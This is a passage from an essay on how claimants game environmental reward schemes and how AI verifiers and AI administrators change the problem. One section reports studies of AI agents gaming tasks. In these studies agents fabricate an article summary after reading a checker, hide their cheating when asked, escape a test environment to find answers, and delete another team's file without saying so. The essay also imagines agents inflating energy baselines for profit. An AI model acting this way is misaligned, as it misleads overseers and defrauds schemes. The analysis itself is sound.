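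The natural remedy in this model is to raise the pass mark by as many points as claimants can afford to fake. A reward of $100 buys 25 points' worth of cheap seed, so the scheme would raise the mark from 60 to 85. Farmers who start below 60 then drop out, as the scheme's designers wanted. But a farmer who starts at 60 and deserves the money has to spend all $100 on cheap seed to get it. The farmer at 50 would have to spend $280 on proper crop to earn $100, so the scheme no longer encourages that farmer to make any real improvement.

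Another remedy is to take a second image in March, when the cheap seed is dead. The farmer at 50 then earns nothing from cheap seed and $20 from a proper crop, so they grow the crop. The scheme can use the same AI model and pass mark. The remedy works because the new evidence is harder to produce without doing what the scheme pays for.

Keeping the rule secret slows people down but doesn't stop them from learning it. If claimants could set a field's score exactly, they could find the pass mark to within a point from seven pass-or-fail answers, because each answer halves the range. Real fields are less predictable, so they would need more answers. A farmer who files one claim a year would learn very little, but a company that files for 5,000 farms could learn the rule in a season. Secrecy can also hurt honest people. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021)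 showed that hiding a rule can make its decisions less accurate, because people misjudge how much they need to change.

AI models that check claims can be fooled. A model may reward features that usually accompany good work, such as a tidy photograph or a long, confident report, and changes too small for a person to notice can change its decision. Human inspectors make mistakes and take bribes, but a trick that fools one may fail on the next. If the same model checks every claim, a trick that works once can work everywhere until someone changes the model.

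Knowing the formula doesn't always help much, though. In the weather-station experiment, simulated stations that exaggerated their readings raised their scores by less than 5% on average.

### Agents that cheat without being asked

People increasingly give whole tasks to AI agents, which will probably include filling in claims. An agent might cheat even if its owner doesn't want it to. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, a paper from May 2026, tested leading models for this in eight settings, and each model gamed the task at least some of the time in most of them.

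Two of the settings resemble an environmental claim. In one, an agent has to record the quarter's confirmed sales, but the valid ones don't reach its quota. Its emails include ways to make up the difference, such as logging a colleague's sale as its own. In the other, an agent has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. It can read the checking program, which only tests whether there is an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, read the program and then made up a summary of an article it had never seen. An agent preparing a carbon claim could make up a missing meter reading in the same way.

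The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding answers that score well. The trained models gamed their tasks 32% to 170% more often. The increase averaged 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others, so the increase may be smaller for the paperwork a claimant needs.

Simple instructions helped. When the researchers told agents not to log invalid sales, gaming in that setting fell to nearly zero. When they told agents to skip any task they couldn't complete, made-up answers to the empty file fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, at 7%. The researchers knew which trick to forbid, but a scheme's designers often won't. The claimant also usually writes the agent's instructions, and may profit from not forbidding the trick.

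The models in that paper are now old, and newer ones differ greatly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures for four other models, taken from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

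| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

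None of these tests involved an environmental scheme, so the rates can't predict how many false claims an agent would file. The tests also didn't measure what a well-behaved model would do if its owner asked it to cheat. They do show that the choice of model can matter a great deal, and in most schemes the claimant makes that choice.

An agent that cheats may also hide it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. Agents have also targeted the verifier. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

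### An agent told only to maximise rewards

There seems to be no documented case of an AI agent gaming an environmental scheme for its owner, so how one would behave has to be inferred. Britain's Demand Flexibility Service is a useful example because the rules for its first winter are known. An Octopus customer who wasted a kilowatt-hour in the three hours before a one-hour test event paid about 41p for it and earned 75p.

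Suppose 100,000 of these customers had an agent that controlled their heating and car charging, with instructions only to maximise their rewards. It could work out from the published rules that wasting 10 kilowatt-hours in each home would make every owner a profit of £3.40 per event. Few people would arrange their afternoon around that amount, but an agent could collect it with no effort from the owner.

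Each home's baseline would rise by 3.3 kilowatts. Over the hour, the customers would receive £750,000 for saving 333 megawatt-hours they were never going to use. The official savings of all Octopus customers that winter averaged about 143 megawatt-hours per event. The effort involved may partly explain why so few of them seem to have gamed the scheme.

The agent in this example doesn't lie, forge a picture or tamper with a meter. Running a heater before an event broke no explicit rule at the time, so a model that almost never cheats in Gray Swan's tests might still do it. A good agent might instead realise that the scheme exists to save electricity and ask its owner before wasting any. Whether it did would depend on how its developer had trained it and what else the owner had said.

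If nobody checked who owned the accounts, an agent could also run thousands where a seller of Ant Forest points runs a dozen. Physical tricks would be harder to automate, since an agent can't stuff cotton into an air sampler unless it controls a robot or persuades a person to do it.

AI may also make it harder to show that anyone intended to cheat. The Camden Yards case relied partly on what stadium staff said they had been told to do. An owner who told an AI agent to maximise rewards could truthfully say they had never heard of baseline inflation. But investigators might have better records, because software can log every action an agent takes. They would need those logs, since the UK tests suggest the agent's own account may not be reliable.

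## What the cases imply for a scheme run by AI

Verra and Gold Standard run the two largest registries of voluntary carbon projects. Both now use software to collect and check some of the data behind a claim, but people still decide whether to issue the credits.

### How much of the work is automated

In February 2026, Verra approved the first credits from a pilot of digital MRV. They went to the Foumbouni-Mitsamiouli solar farm on Grande Comore, an island in the Comoros. A solar farm's credits depend on a short calculation:

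credits = electricity delivered × emissions per unit of the electricity it replaces

SustainCERT, the company that audited the project, receives the electricity readings directly. Its software flags gaps and anomalies, which the project's developer reviewed and addressed, according to SustainCERT (2026). The developer therefore helped to explain odd readings in its own claim, although SustainCERT still had to verify the result and Verra had to approve it.

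Projects in the pilot can receive credits every month or two. After each digital check, a developer can request 80% of the credits. Verra withholds the rest until a full verification a year later, which also covers things a meter can't record, such as whether the developer consulted local people. The solar farm avoids an average of 9,384 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to *Verra's First DMRV Solar Project Pushes Carbon Credits into the Digital Era*, so Verra would withhold about 1,877 credits. These would be worth about $12,000 at the average 2023 price of $6.53 given by Marks and Scotland (2025) in *Scoping Corruption in Voluntary Carbon Markets*.

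Much of this needs no AI. For example, a fixed rule can flag a solar meter that records output at midnight. In *The hardest part of digital MRV wasn't the technology*, SustainCERT's chief executive, Verles (2026), says the company started with renewable energy because metered electricity is relatively unambiguous. She expects land-use projects to be harder because they require interpretation, and she says the pilot is not the end of manual verification.

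Gold Standard's pilot opened in October 2024 and was due to end on 30 October 2026. Gold Standard's *Decision Summary* (2025) describes seven approved projects, three of which use AI. The first treats drinking water in villages and uses AI to estimate bacteria and arsenic from simpler readings, such as acidity and cloudiness. Gold Standard required its developer to document the model and its training data, and told the developer to give its "virtual sensors" a clearer name. The second, in Rwandan schools, uses machine learning to estimate *E. coli* in water and has to check the estimates against laboratory samples. The third, a cookstove project in Latin America, uses AI to process images and make predictions. The other four mainly apply fixed calculations to readings from meters and sensors.

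Human auditors check all of them. Under Gold Standard's *Validation and Verification Requirements* (2025), an auditor must inspect the equipment in person before the first verification. After that, the auditor can work remotely and visit every three years, unless the monitoring changes. Auditors also compare meter readings with invoices, second meters and the equipment's maximum output. These comparisons would catch a solar farm that claimed an impossible output, but a developer who knows when the next visit is due has a long time to hide anything the sensors don't record.

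AI has taken on more of the paperwork. Isometric, which certifies carbon removal, uses it to find missing evidence in project documents before a human verifier opens them, according to Sitarska's *AI-assisted validation in Certify* (2025). By June 2026 its AI agents were reviewing data points alongside human verifiers, according to UKTN's *Isometric raises over £30m to expand AI certification platform* (2026). Verra now sorts its review steps into automated, software-assisted and human ones. Verra's *PACM, Article 6.2, & CORSIA* (2026) gives 63 days for a digital review of a cookstove project and 163 for a traditional one. Across all projects, digital reviews averaged 127 days and traditional ones 169. Verra also introduced checklists and standard wording, so software may not account for all of the difference. The figures also don't show whether faster reviews catch as many false claims.

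| Step | Method | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the solar farm's readings | Automated checks for gaps and anomalies | SustainCERT, then Verra |
| Estimating bacteria in drinking water | AI | Auditor, then Gold Standard |
| Counting meals cooked on a stove | Documented algorithm, which need not be AI | Auditor, then Gold Standard |
| Finding gaps in carbon-removal documents | AI | Human verifier |

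### Counting meals on a stove

Cookstove projects give or sell households a more efficient stove and earn credits for the fuel they save. Developers usually measure the saving over a few days, when people who know that someone is watching may use the new stove more than usual. Gold Standard's *Digital Stove Monitoring, Analysis and Reporting Tool (D-SMART)* (2026) corrects for this with heat or other sensors that stay on a sample of stoves for months. The project is credited for only part of the saving measured in the test:

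share credited = share of homes that still have the stove × (meals per day in normal use ÷ meals per day in the test)

Suppose 90% of homes still have the stove, and those homes cooked two meals a day on it during the test but cook 1.5 in normal use. Normal use is 0.75 of test use, so the project is credited for 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5% of the saving. The ratio of normal use to test use is capped at 1, so a developer gains nothing by getting people to cook more than they did in the test.

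The baseline comes from neighbours who don't have the stove yet. The developer picks them using random directions and records each step so that an auditor can repeat the selection. A cap limits how much fuel the baseline can include.

An algorithm turns the sensor's readings into a count of meals, and an auditor compares a sample of its counts with the raw data. If the error is above 5%, the developer has to reduce the count. But missed meals and falsely counted ones cancel out in this error, so software that misses 20 meals in 100 and counts 20 that never happened has an error of zero. This is reasonable for a project's total, but a scheme that used the same software to pay each household would underpay some and overpay others.

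### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Remedy | What an AI administrator can do | What people have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured harm | Pay no more than removal costs, and cap the quantity | Warn when the reward exceeds the cost | The price, the cap and who may join |
| Baseline inflation | Use a baseline the claimant can't influence | Find similar homes, farms or forests to compare | The baseline formula |
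| Sensor spoofing | Measure independently | Compare the sources and flag conflicts | Who owns and can reach the instruments |
| Blind spots | Observe continuously or at random | Choose random times and read every image | The budget, and what the official count includes |

When participants create harm so they can be paid to remove it, comparing the payment with the cost of removal matters more than monitoring. By 2005, the UN's climate secretariat had shown that HFC-23 credits were worth far more than it cost to burn the gas. An AI administrator could repeat that comparison daily as prices change, but someone with authority over the price would have to act on it.

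Better data can also let developers choose the figure that favours them. A biogas project in Gold Standard's pilot asked to use its own measurements, which showed that 1% to 3% of the gas escapes, instead of the standard assumption of 10%. Measurements are better evidence than an assumption, but if measuring is optional, developers whose tanks leak more than 10% will keep the assumption, and the scheme will overpay on average. Gold Standard could prevent this by requiring every developer to measure.

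A scheme run by AI would still have to pay for independent measurement. In Linfen, officials had tampered with all six air monitors, so comparing them with one another would have proved little. In Punjab, India could make burning late in the day less useful by judging districts on burnt area instead of fires detected at fixed hours. AI can map the burn scars, but a government has to decide to judge districts by that map.

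The table leaves out people who would have acted anyway. A scheme can estimate their share by offering the reward to some applicants at random and comparing them with the rest, as researchers did in Punjab. Software could run that lottery cheaply, though applicants who got nothing might reasonably object.

### How large the penalty has to be

A cheat keeps the gain if nobody finds out, and loses something if somebody does. Their average profit is the gain minus the chance of detection times the loss. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when

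chance of detection × total loss if caught > gain from cheating

A cheat who is caught loses any holdback, the future payments they would have received, and whatever the scheme can collect in repaid rewards and fines.

Suppose a claimant reports 1,000 credits worth $10 each, and 300 of them are false, for a gain of $3,000. The scheme holds back 20% of the payment, or $2,000, until a full check that has a 25% chance of exposing the false credits. If they are exposed, the claimant has to repay the $3,000 and pay a $10,000 fine. For a claimant that can afford this, the average loss is 0.25 × $13,000 = $3,250, which is more than the gain from cheating.

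Now suppose the claimant has spent the money and owns only $1,000. The scheme can keep the $2,000 holdback and take the $1,000. The average loss is $750, so cheating earns $2,250 on average.

| Claimant | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay the fine | $13,000 | More than 23% |
| Owns $1,000, with a 20% holdback | $3,000 | Even certain detection only cancels the gain |
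| Owns $1,000, with a 50% holdback | $6,000 | More than 50% |

Raising the fine to $100,000 would change nothing for the poorer claimant. AI could raise the chance of detection, but in the second row that isn't enough without a larger holdback.

Companies can be in the same position. The bankrupt Rumford paper mill in Maine settled for only about 7% more than it had gained. A firm that expected those terms would find cheating worthwhile unless its chance of being caught was at least 93%. The threat of losing future business may also be weaker than it looks. Marks and Scotland found that carbon registries don't share lists of banned developers and auditors, so a developer barred from one may be able to apply to another.

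A holdback on its own deters small exaggerations better than large ones. If a full check has a 50% chance of catching a false claim, a cheat facing a 20% holdback loses an average of 10% of the year's credits. Exaggerating by 5% is therefore unprofitable on average, but exaggerating by 30% is still profitable unless a lie that size is much easier to catch.

### Giving claimants more to lose

Dobakhshari, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *A Reputation-Based Contract for Repeated Crowdsensing with Costly Verification*, designed a contract that puts more of a claimant's earnings at risk without a fine. An operator pays a sensor's owner for careful measurements in two rounds, and checks at random whether the owner did the work. Each round gives the owner a score in dollars, which falls to zero if a check catches a lie. The payments are

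first payment = first score

second payment = (1 − w) × first score + w × second score

If w is 1, the second payment ignores the past. If w is 0.5, a lie caught in the first round reduces both payments.

Suppose the work costs the owner $10 a round. When w is 1, the operator's best contract pays at most $10. An owner who skips the work saves $10 and risks $10, so only checking every time removes the profit. When w is 0.5, the contract pays up to $20 a round, and a good first score is worth $20 immediately and $10 later. Skipping the work then saves $10 but risks $30, so checking one time in three is enough if a dollar later is worth the same as a dollar now. If each check costs $2, the model predicts that the chance of an honest first report rises from 80% when w is 1 to 93% when w is 0.5.

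In the model, the higher payments cost the operator more than it gains, so an operator that cares only about its own profit does best with no reputation scores. The scores also stop working in the last round, when the owner has no later payment to lose, so the operator has to check every time. A real scheme would face the same problem with farmers about to retire or companies about to close.

Dobakhshari and colleagues assume that checks are never wrong, and that they test how much work the owner did, not whether the measurements are true. An owner who took every reading from a badly placed sensor would pass. A patient cheat could also build a reputation by behaving well until the checks become rare, then make one large false claim. A scheme could limit this by always checking claims above a certain size.

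### Publishing the rules or hiding them

Published rules help cheats, as Britain's baseline formula and the American calendar for air monitors both showed.

But outsiders also used published information to find many of the faults in these schemes, including those in the HFC-23 and pig-manure credits. They could not do the same for Khandwa's water award, because its entries are closed to the public. Secrecy also favours large claimants, who see enough decisions to work out a hidden rule.

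There is a stronger case for publishing how the scheme calculates payments and what evidence it accepts, and hiding only which claims it will check and when. Choosing claims at random stays useful even if everyone knows how the draw works. The scheme can publish the draw afterwards so claimants can confirm that nobody singled them out. Gold Standard similarly requires developers to record the random directions they followed to choose households.

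An AI model is riskier to publish than a formula, because a cheat with a copy could test thousands of fake photographs on it in private. The scheme could instead give an independent auditor full access and publish the model's error rates. Claimants would still need to see the evidence used against them, even if that reveals something about how the model works.

### Paying quickly or checking first

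Fast payment matters most to people with little money. In Punjab, only the contract that paid part of the money upfront reduced burning. A scheme that withheld all payment until after a full check might be very hard to cheat but have no effect on the environment.

Early payments are also hard to recover, and most of the Punjab farmers who took one never earned the rest of the payment. A buyer may use a false carbon credit to offset real emissions before the full check, and taking money back from the developer doesn't remove those emissions from the air.

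The size of the holdback should depend on how uncertain the reading is and how much harm a false claim does. Twenty percent may be plenty for a solar farm whose output an auditor can compare with electricity bills. It would not have covered the nearly 30% excess in California's forest credits. A scheme could also hold back less from small farmers and accept some losses, since the amounts are small and waiting is harder for them.

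### Accusing honest people

AI makes frequent checks cheap, but each check is another chance to accuse someone wrongly. Suppose 100 of a scheme's 10,000 participants cheat, and each check flags a cheat 20% of the time and an honest person 0.5% of the time.

| Checks per year | Cheats flagged at least once | Honest people flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 12 | 93 | 578 |

Monthly checks catch almost every cheat, but six in seven of the people they flag are honest. If a human reviewer then has a 90% chance of judging each case correctly, the scheme will punish 84 cheats and 58 honest people. With a 99% chance, the number of honest people punished would fall to about six.

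These figures assume that each month's errors are independent. In practice, the scheme may repeatedly flag the same honest people, such as the owner of a weather station in a frosty hollow. Fewer people would then face false accusations, but those who did would face them month after month, and the repeated flags would make them look guiltier.

At $20 per review, monthly checks would also lead to about $13,400 in review costs, compared with $1,400 for a yearly check. The scheme would pay about $165 for each extra cheat it flagged. This may be worthwhile if the checks also deter other people from cheating, but it makes little sense where a cheat takes only $50 a year.

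STEPN, an app that pays users in tokens for walking and running, shows how a technical fault can lead an AI system to accuse real users of cheating. In 2022 it introduced an AI system to find bots, and the system flagged some real users. According to CryptoSlate's *STEPN new Anti-Cheat is flagging users as bots*, STEPN apologised and said an attack had flooded its servers with traffic, so the AI received no data from those users and classed them as bots. The explanation comes only from STEPN, which gave no error rate. If that explanation is right, the system treated missing data as evidence of cheating.

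Ignoring missing data creates the opposite problem. Gold Standard leaves a stove out of the calculation if its sensor fails, and applies a lower estimate only when more than 20% of the sensors yield no valid data. Suppose a developer monitors 100 stoves, and households cook two meals a day on each of 80 stoves and never use the other 20. The true average is 1.6 meals a day. If the sensors on the 20 unused stoves all went missing, the calculated average would rise to 2 without triggering the lower estimate, and the project could earn up to 25% more credits. An auditor might notice which sensors had disappeared, and the developer has to replace them, but the developer can still profit from losing some sensors.

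An automatic flag should delay a payment, and only a person who has examined the evidence should impose a fine or a ban. The accused needs to see the readings, be able to offer other evidence, and get an answer by a fixed date. Otherwise the delay from a false flag can do as much damage as a fine, particularly to someone who has already bought seed or equipment. The scheme should also publish how many appeals succeed, because those appeals are some of the best evidence of a verifier's mistakes.

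### Who should be able to change the payment rule

The earlier schemes took from a few months to six years to correct a bad rule. The starting points in the table differ because not every scheme had a clear first warning.

| Scheme | Starting point | Correction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 credits | Schneider's warning, October 2004 | Board suspends the revised method, 2010 | About 6 years |
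| Renewable Heat Incentive | Scheme opens, November 2012 | Lower rate for heavy use, November 2015 | 3 years |
| Punjab's fire count | Dispute over late burning, by 2024 | States told to watch after 3pm, October 2026 | About 2 years |
| Demand Flexibility Service | Scheme opens, November 2022 | Adjustment removed before the next winter | Less than a year |
| Maine's paper mills | Rumford inflates its baseline, July 2007 | Higher minimum offer price, February 2008 | 7 months |

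Detection was rarely the slow part. Officials in Beijing noticed the blocked air samplers in Xi'an within about a month. The HFC-23 board already had the calculations and adopted caps soon after the first warning, but then took years to deal with factories that produced up to those caps. The electricity operators moved faster, perhaps because they could change their own rules and had not promised anyone twenty years of payments. An AI administrator that found faults sooner would save little time if the people in charge took just as long to act.

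The best argument for letting the AI change the rule itself is that it could do so sooner. In the earlier example of agents inflating baselines in 100,000 British homes, the loss over the 13 events that Octopus joined would have come to almost £10 million before anyone rewrote the formula, but software could have changed it after the first event.

An AI running the scheme would need a goal, and both the AI and claimants could game it. If its operators judged it by recorded savings, it would have a reason to keep any rule that overstated them. If they judged it by how little it spent, it could reject honest claims. Claimants could also learn which behaviour makes the AI raise a price or relax a cap, and stage it.

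Honest people also need stable rules. A farmer who buys a digester because of a published price could lose a lot of money if software cuts the price a month later. Even if the cut is justified, other farmers will hesitate to invest next time. The Renewable Heat Incentive had the opposite fault, because it promised twenty years of payments at a rate nobody had tested properly.

Some changes can be automatic without giving the AI any discretion. ISO New England ended the Maine scheme by tying its minimum offer price to fuel prices. Northern Ireland could have tied its heat payments to the price of wood pellets. People approve a formula like this once, and everyone can see in advance how the payment will change.

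For anything else, an AI administrator should be able to pause suspicious payments for a short, fixed period and propose a new rule, but a named person or board should decide whether to adopt it. The new rule should apply only to later claims, unless the claimant committed fraud. The decision also needs a deadline, with a published default that applies if the deadline is missed. Resuming payments automatically would let cheats benefit from a slow decision, while keeping them frozen would leave honest claimants without money they are owed. Holding the disputed money in a separate account would at least keep it from cheats and prevent the scheme from profiting from its own delay, but a farmer waiting for it would still have to find another way to pay for seed.
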